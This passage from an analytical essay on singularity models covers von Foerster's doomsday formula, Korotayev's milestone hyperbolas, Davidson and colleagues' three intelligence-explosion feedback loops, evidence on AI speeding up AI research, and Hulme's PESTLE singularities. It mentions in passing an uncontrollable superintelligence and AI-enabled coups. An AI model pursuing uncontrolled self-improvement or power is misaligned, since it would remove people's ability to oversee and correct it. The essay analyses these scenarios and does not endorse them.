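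There are physical reasons to expect some slowing eventually. Even if a civilization expands at the speed of light, the volume it can reach grows only as the cube of time, so exponential growth would eventually outpace it. Knowledge is less obviously tied to resources. Physics does cap the information that matter can hold, but the cap for a kilogram of matter one metre across is around 10<sup>43</sup> bits, which rules out infinite information but still allows an enormous amount.

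### Solomonoff's research community

Ray Solomonoff's argument that each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last also has a fuller version, with a budget in it. Let C be the effective size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community at the start counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Solomonoff needed two rules:

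C′ = Rx and (ln x)′ = AC

The price of computing determines how many artificial researchers a given budget can buy, and a larger research community lowers that price faster. If the human community alone doubles computing per dollar every four years, A is ln 2 divided by 4, or about 0.173.

To combine the rules, take the rate of change of C′. It is Rx′, which equals Rx × AC, or ACC′. That is also the rate of change of AC<sup>2</sup>/2, so C′ and AC<sup>2</sup>/2 can differ only by a constant. At the start C and x are both 1 and C′ is R, which fixes the constant:

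C′ = A(C<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + R

For large C, this equation behaves like the φ = 2 case, so C must reach infinity in finite time. The date of the singularity is the integral of dC/[A(C<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + R] from C = 1 to infinity. Calculating it directly gives slightly earlier dates than Sandberg prints.

| R | Singular date in Sandberg (years) | Direct integration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
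| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The discrepancy is a month or two each time and makes no material difference. It may have arisen because a computer solving the equation in small steps tends to underestimate a curve that bends upwards.

The date of the singularity depends only weakly on the budget. With a budget a hundred times smaller, the singularity takes less than five times as long to arrive. On the smallest budget, the community takes 15 years to double, which would not look dramatic to an observer at that point. It takes about five more years to reach ten times its original size, and then goes to infinity in little more than a year.

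Solomonoff's model measures time from the point when machines can do research at nearly a human level, so it gives no calendar date for the singularity. He expected growth after that point because machine intelligence would become cheaper than human intelligence, and a machine that was expensive to train could be copied. But the singularity depends mostly on the second rule, which keeps progress in computing proportional to the number of researchers forever, no matter how many discoveries they have already made or how long a chip factory takes to build. If each doubling needs more research than the last, the singularity comes later and may not happen at all.

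### The population formula that expired in November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. Their result, with t as the year, was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes the growth law behind the doomsday prediction as N′ = aN<sup>1+k</sup>, with k close to 1, so φ is about 2. As in the worked example, each doubling takes half of the time remaining. Under this law, a doubling would take about 33 years from 1960. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that it would take five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

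Von Foerster's group offered a reason for the shape. Crowding slows the growth of a fruit fly population in a bottle because the flies compete, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The economist Michael Kremer later proposed a mechanism for this idea. More people means more inventors, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population, and better technology feeds more people. As long as numbers rise until everyone is at subsistence, population grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which is φ = 2 again. Kremer also found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size through most of history.

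The formula predicted that the population would become infinite in mid-November 2026, and von Foerster picked Friday the 13th, his birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called the day a joke and pointed out that the fit had an error of five and a half years either way. The day has passed. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026, increasing by 0.83 per cent a year. The formula gives about 475 billion for the same day. The United Nations (2024) expected the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly.

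Accounts differ on when the formula failed. Shendruk puts the peak of population growth in the 1960s, soon after the paper appeared, and Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, has the real curve leaving the fitted one from the early 1970s. But Willms found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. These accounts are compatible because the population was already above the formula's figure in 1960, at about 3 billion against 2.8 billion. After growth stopped accelerating, the formula's figure took some twenty-five years to overtake the actual population, so checking only the totals would not have revealed the change for a generation.

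Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for. Demographers had objected at once that the equation was absurd near its end date, since a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) repeats that objection and includes the economist Javier Birchenall's conclusion that the equation's failure is a warning against extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected something to limit the population.

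Rocha is right about the intention, and the paper's claim was conditional on past growth continuing. But with that condition it predicted very little, because any equation with φ above 1 has to fail before the date when it reaches infinity. Von Foerster's equation did not indicate that growth would depart from it half a century before that date, or that smaller families would be the cause.

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen thought that technology could keep accelerating even if population growth did not, because parents with fewer children invest more in each, and better-educated people contribute more to technology. In the equations he borrowed from Korotayev, however, technology grows in proportion to population times technology. If the population is constant, φ = 1 and technology grows exponentially, with no singular date. For a singularity, education per head would have to keep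 rising, or something other than people would have to start inventing. Machines that do research could do this, but two thousand years of population data provide no evidence that they will.

### Milestones from the Milky Way to the internet

Complexity, unlike population, has no unit. Modis drew an S-curve and Kurzweil an exponential from the same list of 27 milestones, which runs from the first stars of the Milky Way, ten billion years ago, to the internet and the human genome. Modis assumed that each jump in complexity was inversely proportional to the time before the next one, so its size depends entirely on the dates of the milestones.

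Korotayev thinks both the exponential and Kurzweil's conclusion are wrong. He turned each gap between milestones into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years counts as 0.01 milestones a year, and looked for the curve that fitted best. It was a hyperbola:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

In 1829, two hundred years before the singular date, this gives about one great shift per century. In the year 29 it gives one per thousand years, and two billion years ago one per billion. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for the rate and an ordinary scale for time, an exponential would be a straight line, but these points curve steeply upwards. They lie on a straight line only when both scales are logarithmic, as points on a hyperbola do. Kurzweil had published the data in that form, and a few pages later he printed a hyperbola to explain what a mathematical singularity is, but he did not connect the two.

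Korotayev then repeated the analysis on a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" compiled by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work and shared no sources, and their lists hardly match for long stretches of prehistory. The best fit was nevertheless 1.886/(2027 − t)<sup>1.01</sup>. Both curves account for 99.9 per cent of the variation, and the second has the same singularity date as von Foerster's equation.

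Korotayev takes the singular date to mark an inflection point, after which the evolution of complexity on Earth slows down over the long term, and he believes the slowing has already started. Read literally, the hyperbola would instead have the pace of change rise by orders of magnitude about now. He reasons from the population curve, which has the same form and nearly the same singular date, and which bent away from its hyperbola decades before that date. Modis reached a similar view from his S-curve, on which change was fastest around the year 2000. Korotayev and Modis have analysed the data behind Kurzweil's best-known graph more closely than anyone else, and both forecast a slowdown where Kurzweil forecast acceleration.

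Neither forecast follows from the fit. A hyperbola has no inflection point, so Korotayev has to take his from population trends and from studies, mostly of the 2000s and 2010s, that found scientific and economic growth slowing. The dates also agree less than they seem to. Panov's own method put the singularity in his data at 2004. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from a similar series, and in 1909 the historian Henry Adams got 1921 by one calculation and 2025 by another. Sandberg reports that Gerald Hawkins derived a series of "mindsteps" converging on 2053 from only five data points. Korotayev says the near-identical dates in his three cases are due in large part to coincidence.

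### Selected events and the nearness of the present

People who compile lists of milestones choose which events to include, and can fit them to their expectations without noticing. Modis's list includes the first orangutan. Another entry, dated 1,440 years ago, combines the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, which were centuries apart. Korotayev says he took such lists seriously only when two independent ones gave the same curve, and he has many complaints about how both compilers selected and dated their events.

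Using independent sources does not protect against a bias that both compilers share. Sandberg names one such bias, which is that people have more information about recent times and find recent events more dramatic. A chronicler in the year 1000, whose knowledge thins out with distance, might pick out events 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before his own day. The gap after each event is half its age, so the rate is exactly 2/(1000 − t). This is Korotayev's hyperbola with almost the same numerator, but it puts the singularity in the chronicler's own lifetime. A chronicler in any other century who chose events the same way would also find a singularity in his own lifetime.

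The near-perfect fit cannot distinguish real acceleration from fading memory, because both produce it. The data also span about eight powers of ten, so an error of several centuries in an ancient date does not visibly worsen the fit. The acceleration may still be real. A pure memory effect would put the singularity at the "present" of Modis's list, but Korotayev's date is some thirty years later, and few people would deny that more has changed since 1800 than in the two centuries before.

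This bias affects data on world population and economic output less, though old estimates of both are rough. Robin Hanson found that a few successive exponential growth modes fitted the history of world output better than a hyperbola did. Sandberg adds that people who believe in a singularity are more likely to try curves that contain one.

He gives less weight to the objection that an infinite result discredits a model. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also produce infinities, which physicists take to mark where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model is likewise a sign that some factor left out of the equation will take over first. In Rein Taagepera's 1979 model of population, technology and resources, for example, growth starts out hyperbolic but never reaches infinity. If resources run short early, the population levels off and probably falls. If the population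 grows large while resources last, its growth becomes doubly exponential. Growth follows the same hyperbola in both cases until the change, so the hyperbola cannot be used to predict which will happen.

Sandberg would judge a model by how well it fits the past and present, away from the date at which it goes to infinity. Von Foerster's formula met that standard until about 1970 and has failed it since. The milestone curve is harder to judge. Korotayev's equation, continued from the last entry on Modis's list (1995), puts the next great shifts in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the second half of 2026. It is easy to find a candidate for each of those years, but it would be as easy for four other years, because neither Modis nor Panov left a rule for deciding what counts as a milestone before historians have chosen it.

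## Three kinds of intelligence explosion, told apart by feedback loop

A growth exponent measures how strongly progress speeds up further progress, but many causes could produce the same exponent. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divided Good's explosion by cause. AI can improve through better software, better chips or more chips, and AI could eventually take over the work behind each.

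### Three loops and their delays

Each kind of improvement could form a feedback loop:

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques that go into AI. The central case is a company such as OpenAI whose AI does all the work of its researchers and engineers.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of the semiconductor industry, at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Better chips then run more and better AI.
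- In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the chip factories and run them. The extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots.

Software has the shortest delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements to an existing model, such as fine-tuning, take much less. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but the design makes little difference until many of the chips have been made. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that matching the existing stock with new chips would take roughly a year. New factories take several years to build.

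They expect AI to take over the loops in the same order. Software would come first because the research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate the training data they need from their own work. Chip technology would take longer because knowledge often passes from master to apprentice at other companies, the tasks are more varied, and testing an idea can require a physical experiment. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

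### Three explosions

The three loops can combine in seven ways, but earlier loops would probably keep running when later ones start, which leaves three likely combinations. In a software explosion, AI improving software is enough for rapid progress. In an AI-technology explosion, rapid progress also requires AI to improve chip technology, though people can still build and run the factories. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops.

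An AI-technology explosion would probably be less sudden than a software explosion, even though adding a feedback loop can only speed progress up. It would happen only if software alone had not already caused an explosion and progress had to wait for chips.

The three would also distribute power differently. In a software explosion, whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can pull ahead without anyone else's help. That would most likely happen in the United States, and power could end up with one country or even one company, whose leaders might use AI to stage a coup. In an AI-technology explosion, the owners of chips and algorithms would also depend on suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, because it needs mines, construction and energy. China and the Gulf states could play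 a large part in it, since they can expand industry quickly. But if a large software explosion came first, the leading company might be too far ahead for any of these suppliers to bargain with.

Davidson and colleagues describe three sequences that they find fairly plausible. They measure progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with software efficiency. Halving the calculations a program needs for the same job counts as doubling effective compute.

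- Gradual: software and chip technology are not enough, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024. It accelerates until effective compute doubles within months or less.
- Bumpy: a software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold, then slows. Explosions that also depend on chips follow later and start slowly.
- Rapid: software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

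They think strategists have neglected the gradual and bumpy cases, in which AI far above human level arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. They also think a leap to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because compute is limited and training takes time.

Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary". Chip design could be a separate loop, since it produces results much sooner than ASML's research on chip-printing machines, and basic materials science could be another. They also don't specify how fast progress must be to count as an explosion. If replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster in one step, that could count even if progress didn't keep accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use "intelligence explosion" only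 for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. None of the three loops would count by that definition, since all run into physical limits.

### Odds of acceleration and room to grow

Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, each advance in capability, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. For software that improves itself, r above 1 is the same condition as φ above 1 in the growth equations.

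For software, Davidson and colleagues used estimates from the research group Epoch, which compared past gains in efficiency with the research behind them and found values of r from 0.8 to 3.5 in several areas of AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted the evidence to account for shortages of compute and for AI becoming smarter as well as cheaper to run, and estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates above and below 1 and warns that the available measures of research input and output are very imperfect.

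The evidence for chip technology is more favourable. In the past, each doubling of research and development produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Research and development included equipment as well as thought, so the return on thought alone is lower, but probably still above 1. For chip production, the argument is mostly theoretical. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which makes r equal to 1, and any improvement in the robots' design raises r. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

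| Loop | Odds of acceleration from this loop alone | Room to grow, in powers of ten | Explosion once this loop joins the earlier ones | Combined odds | Combined room, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 12 | Software | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | 65% | 6 | AI-technology | 75% | 18 |
| Chip production | 80% | 5 | Full-stack | 90% | 23 |

These odds assume that AI has already automated the loops, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the 90 per cent is not the chance that a full-stack explosion will happen. The numbers are also very rough. If the strengths of the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough by itself would be about 83 per cent, and the combined figure would be at least that high. A combined figure of 75 per cent makes sense only if the loops tend to be strong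 or weak together.

Davidson and Houlden later put the odds for software at about 60 per cent, but the figure adds little evidence. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of r between 0.4 and 3.6, and 58 per cent of that range lies above 1. A slightly different range chosen from the same data would give different odds.

The room for growth depends on physical limits. An AI as capable as a top human might at first need 10<sup>29</sup> calculations to train, while a human uses about 10<sup>24</sup> learning over a lifetime. Matching human efficiency would be a gain of five powers of ten, and Davidson and colleagues guess that another seven might be possible, though their summary gives 13 in all. Chips could improve about a hundredfold with present methods and a millionfold near Landauer's limit, a physical minimum for the energy that ordinary computing uses. Chip production could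 grow by five powers of ten using energy captured on Earth, and by nine more if solar panels in space captured the Sun's entire output. In recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought a jump about as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the software loop alone would have room for about four such jumps.

The software limit is the least certain of these. Davidson and Houlden put it between 6 and 16 powers of ten above the level at which AI can replace all human AI researchers. One of them explained, in a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, that the part of the estimate beyond human efficiency came from asking various people to guess how large the gains could be. He agreed that a much wider range would be fair, with more weight on very dramatic explosions.

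### How returns change the doubling time

Suppose AI has just taken over software research and r stays at 1.2. Each doubling of software then requires 2<sup>1/1.2</sup>, or 1.78, times as much research as the last. But the last doubling also doubled the amount of research that AI can do per month, so the next one takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. For any constant r, the factor is

2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

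Suppose the first doubling takes one month. This is close to Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates, in which software had been doubling about every seven months and full automation would make it double eight times as fast.

| | r = 0.4 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 2.83 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 8.2 years | 5 months | 4.0 months | 2.3 months |
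| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | about 1,500 years | 10 months | 6.3 months | 2.5 months |
| Time to infinity | never | never | 9.2 months | 2.5 months |

At r = 0.4, the feedback loop soon dies out. The columns for 1 and 1.2 are on opposite sides of the threshold, but their times to a thousandfold gain differ by less than four months. In the middle estimate, most of the rapid progress comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, which the example assumes. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 2 to 32 for that speed-up.

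The example also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research, but researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and must share the compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden account for this with a factor p, usually below 1, so that each doubling takes 2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup> times as long as the last. Their r already reflects the same losses, so p changes how quickly the doubling time shrinks or grows, but not whether it shrinks or grows. With p = 0.5 and r = 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes 7.8 months instead of 6.3.

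A constant r also leaves out the limit on what software can achieve. Davidson and Houlden subtract a fixed amount from r at each doubling, so that it reaches zero at that limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 12 powers of ten away, there are about 40 doublings to go and r falls by 0.03 at each. After seven doublings r is below 1 and progress stops accelerating, when software has improved only about a hundredfold, or two of the twelve powers of ten. With p = 1, the shortest doubling takes about 19 days. A thousandfold gain takes a little over seven months and a millionfold gain about two years, by which time progress is close to its speed before automation.

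Finally, the example ignores training time. At r = 3.6 the tenth doubling takes eight hours, while training a new model takes months. Some of the progress could come from adjusting existing models, and AI could use some of its gains to train models faster. Davidson and Houlden found that allowing for retraining did not change their broad conclusion that AI had about a 60 per cent chance of making more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of making more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both software and compute, although their estimate held compute fixed. They called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

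### Harder ideas, scarce compute and human work

Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a constant number of researchers has produced ever slower growth. AI adds researchers whose ability grows with the technology, and Cunningham and colleagues show how much this must contribute for growth to accelerate. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by 0.4 per cent directly, and by another 0.5 per cent by making AI more capable. The total is 0.9, which is less than 1, so growth still slows. If the second figure were 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

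According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could last for more than one power of ten. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. The ceiling example suggests that they disagree partly about whether progress has to keep accelerating or only stay faster than it was before automation. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates for about two powers of ten but stays faster than before automation for about six.

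Compute is a more serious obstacle for the software explosion. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and adding researchers would not increase the supply of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace research compute. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a version that accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments on the largest models, they are strong complements, and extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute.

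If labour and compute had equal weight in Davidson and Houlden's model, ten times as many researchers with the same chips would do about 3.2 times as much research. If labour and compute were strong complements, they would do hardly any more. Davidson and Houlden assume something in between. How much more research they would do depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale. Existing data cannot settle this because research compute and wages are poorly measured, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* proposes randomized trials.

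The three-way division partly answers the objection that compute is a bottleneck. A shortage of chips could prevent a software explosion, but the chip technology and chip production loops could relieve it. An explosion would still be possible, though it would be slower and depend on more countries, as in the gradual scenario.

Another obstacle is work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve. Greater efficiency gives more AI research per unit of compute, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so a thousand times as much AI labour helps little if every project still depends on the same few human decisions. A doubling that comes only from efficiency is therefore worth less than one that also removes human tasks. Davidson and colleagues avoid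 this problem by giving odds that assume full automation has been reached, but the remaining human tasks could greatly delay that point.

Even a successful software loop might have a narrow result. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at optimizing AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. Measuring the explosion by effective compute would then overstate its effects outside the laboratory.

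### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The evidence from 2026 concerns the software loop before full automation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

AI was nevertheless doing much of the coding. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the same report. AI wrote over 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. About 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If the share of AI-written code can double in five months without clearly speeding up research, writing code was probably not the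 main bottleneck. For example, if coding takes a quarter of a project's time, making it instantaneous shortens the project by only a quarter.

In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

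His statement and the October report can both be true. AI's help may be keeping progress on its old trend while new ideas become harder to find. Removing that help would then slow research down, even though adding it had not visibly sped research up. Kavukcuoglu also linked self-improvement to a faster launch schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not successive advances in capability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which could also explain faster progress. The October report is the better evidence on acceleration because it addresses the question directly, though it covers one company at one time.

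Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how far the loop is from sustaining itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and calculated that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain has been around 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9 per cent and 4-fold at 15 per cent. The gap is uncertain because engineers can misjudge how much AI helps them, and faster engineering is not the same as faster research. There is also ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

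Both findings are compatible with the odds that Davidson and colleagues gave, which apply only after full automation, and neither directly tests r beyond that point. Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues asked them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The share of code that AI writes is easier to count, but it doesn't provide any of this information.

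## Hulme's six, later seven, singularities

Daniel Hulme divides the singularity by area of life, whereas Davidson and colleagues divided the intelligence explosion by cause. He is Chief AI Officer of the advertising group WPP. He also heads Satalia, an AI company that WPP bought, and Conscium, a start-up that studies machine consciousness.

### A PESTLE of singularities

In Super Data Science Podcast's *Superintelligence and the Six Singularities* (2024), Hulme said he had heard people speak of a technological, an economic and an environmental singularity. The first was Kurzweil's, and the second came from Hulme's friend Calum Chace, who writes about what happens when machines do most human work. Hulme noticed that all three adjectives belong to PESTLE, a checklist business students learn, whose letters stand for political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. He asked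 himself, "is there a PESTLE of singularities?", and looked for events to put under the other three headings.

Hulme put curing death under the social heading, an idea he had already been discussing with people. He worked out the political singularity around 2019 or 2020, while thinking about Brexit and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a consultancy used the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigning.

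HealthKnowledge's *The impact of political, economic, socio-cultural, environmental and other external influences* traces the checklist to Francis Aguilar, who in 1967 sorted the outside influences on a business into economic, technical, political and social. According to RapidBI's *Welcome to our page on Pestle Analysis*, Arnold Brown soon rearranged Aguilar's four categories as STEP for the Institute of Life Insurance in the United States. Later users turned this into PEST and added headings for law and the environment. STEEPLE, which Open University's *What is strategic human resource management?* describes alongside PESTLE, also has a heading for ethics. In every version, a planner goes through the headings and notes what outside influences might affect a particular organisation or policy. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, tells planners to treat each change as both a threat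 and an opportunity.

Hulme says each entry should be "a point in time that we can't see beyond", an idea he takes from black holes. This is Vinge's prediction horizon, which Hulme applies to each area of life separately. He also tries to give every entry a good and a bad outcome, much as ICAEW recommends for business planning. In the table, the first six events come from slides for one of his talks (Hulme, in *Rethinking AI and its impact on marketing and humanity*), and the outcomes come mainly from the podcast. The seventh comes from an interview in AI Magazine (2026), by which time he had switched to STEEPLE.

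| Heading | Event | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | We no longer know what is true | People lose faith in whatever they see and hear, and in their institutions | Technology lets people authenticate what is true |
| Environmental | We create uncontrollable ecological collapse | Humanity loses control of its ecosystem | Humanity gains control and needs much less energy |
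| Social | We cure death | None given | People who keep repairing their bodies need not die |
| Technological | We create a superintelligence | People become the second most intelligent species, beside a machine they cannot control | The machine shares values such as cooperation and altruism |
| Legal | Surveillance becomes ubiquitous | States or criminals predict and influence people to gain wealth and power | Authorities can prevent crimes before they happen |
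| Economic | We automate the majority of paid labour | Jobs vanish faster than economies can adjust, and unrest follows | Essentials cost almost nothing, and people are free to contribute as they like |
| Ethical | Machines gain consciousness and deserve moral consideration | People make conscious machines suffer without realizing it | Machines that can feel prove safer than machines that cannot |

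The pairs are uneven. Hulme said only that he did not know what a world that had cured death would look like. His host, Jon Krohn, supplied the drawback, suggesting that people who could live for ever might never dare to go outside. For superintelligence, Hulme advised people to "look busy, be nice to each other" and hope that it leaves for another dimension. More seriously, he proposed evolving AI systems in surroundings where they must cooperate to survive, though he did not think this would be completely reliable.

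### How the entries changed

Hulme has reworded several entries, and some of the new wordings describe different events. The slides are undated, but they list Conscium, which he founded in 2024, so they may be no older than the podcast. Some of the differences may come from fitting an idea into one line.

The environmental entry differs most across the sources. The slides describe only a disaster, "uncontrollable ecological collapse". In the podcast it is the point where humanity either loses or gains control of its ecosystem. In January 2026 it was losing or *regaining* control, which implies that humanity once had it. In 2024 Hulme thought that AI could "significantly reduce" the energy needed to run the planet, and by 2026, AI Magazine reports, he thought it could "easily halve" that energy.

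Hulme told Krohn that the political singularity was the point where people either can or cannot authenticate what is true. One or the other is always the case, so this longer definition gives no date. The slide is clearer because it describes an ability that people have and could lose.

Hulme's definition of the legal singularity shifted from surveillance to predicting and influencing behaviour. On the slides, surveillance only has to become ubiquitous. In the January 2026 interview, it has to be so ubiquitous that whoever controls it can easily predict and manipulate behaviour. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Purposeful, Frugal and Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a podcast published that May, mentions prediction and influence but not surveillance. A city with a camera on every corner could meet the slides' definition long before anyone could predict what its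 residents would do.

For the economic singularity, the slides mention only the automation of most paid labour, while the boxed list in AI Magazine includes a good outcome in the definition by adding that humans "can focus on making the world a better place". The interview itself still describes two radically different futures and calls this the singularity that troubles Hulme most, although he had called it his favourite in 2024.

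The ethical entry first got its own heading in STEEPLE, but Hulme had already discussed the subject in 2024. While explaining the technological singularity, he spoke at length about machine consciousness. He argued that people might have a duty of care towards AI systems, and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "mindcrime" for the harm they might do to conscious ones. Hulme also holds that there is "no such thing as AI ethics", because ethics is about intent, which AI systems lack, so a biased system is a failure of engineering or safety. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, he makes an exception for conscious machines, where someone might have to decide whether turning one off is wrong. This is consistent with his view of ethics, because the decision and the intent would be human.

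By then Hulme had made the list part of a wider classification of AI risks. Micro risks come from deploying a system carelessly, malicious risks include terrorists using AI to develop pathogens, and macro risks are the singularities. Acquia's *Rethinking AI* (2026) reports that he presented all seven singularities in a London keynote as changes already "reshaping society".

### One event for every letter

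A checklist like PESTLE is useful because it reminds people of things they might otherwise overlook, such as surveillance when they are absorbed in superintelligence. But Hulme looked for one singularity under each heading, so the number he found depended on the number of headings. He found six with PESTLE and seven with a version that had one more heading. HealthKnowledge describes another version, PESTELI, whose last letter stands for industry, and with that one he would presumably have looked for an industrial singularity.

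Business planners using HealthKnowledge's template rate each factor from critical to unimportant, or as unknown, so they do not have to find something important under every heading. The template also suggests that the original four headings are enough for most purposes, because legislation usually belongs under politics, ethics under social or political matters, and the environment under any of the four. Hulme might have had four singularities if he had followed that advice.

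Hulme's labels are also loose enough to cover quite different events. *What is the “AI singularity”?*, an undated article from his company, Satalia, uses the same six labels and imagines each singularity in 2045. In its political singularity, AI proposes and enacts policy and nobody needs elections. In its legal singularity, AI drafts, interprets and enforces the law in real time. Hulme describes neither. A country could hand its policy to machines while its citizens still knew what was true, and deepfakes could destroy trust in a country that people still governed. If there were one obvious political turning point ahead, Hulme and his company would probably have picked the same one. Satalia calls the six "thought experiments" and allows that a singularity may never come.

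Allowing one event per heading also leaves Kurzweil's merger of people and machines without a place of its own among the seven. The labels are inconsistent too. "Technological" refers to where the change comes from, while "social" refers to where it is felt, since a cure for death would come from medicine. Laetus in Praesens' *Emerging Memetic Singularity in the Global Knowledge Society* (2009), which starts without the checklist, has a very different list of ten varieties, including a communication singularity, a spiritual one and a singularity of planetary consciousness. Only the technological singularity is on both lists.

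None of this makes the individual events less likely. Surveillance that can predict behaviour would be a serious change whether or not Hulme came to it through a mnemonic. But an event's place on the list is not evidence that it will happen, and we can't infer anything about the world from the fact that there are seven.

### Separate events or effects of superintelligence?

Krohn introduced the six singularities as things that superintelligence is "expected to unleash", but Hulme's definitions do not require superintelligence. Ecosystems could collapse without any AI, and deepfakes and mass surveillance already exist without superhuman machines. A conscious machine would not have to be clever either, since Hulme treats intelligence and consciousness as distinct. He once set out to model the brains of bumblebees, which behave in impressive ways with only a million neurons. So the environmental,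 political, legal and ethical singularities could all happen without the technological one. Curing death and automating most paid work would probably need much better AI than today's, but that AI might be a collection of specialized systems instead of a single superior mind.

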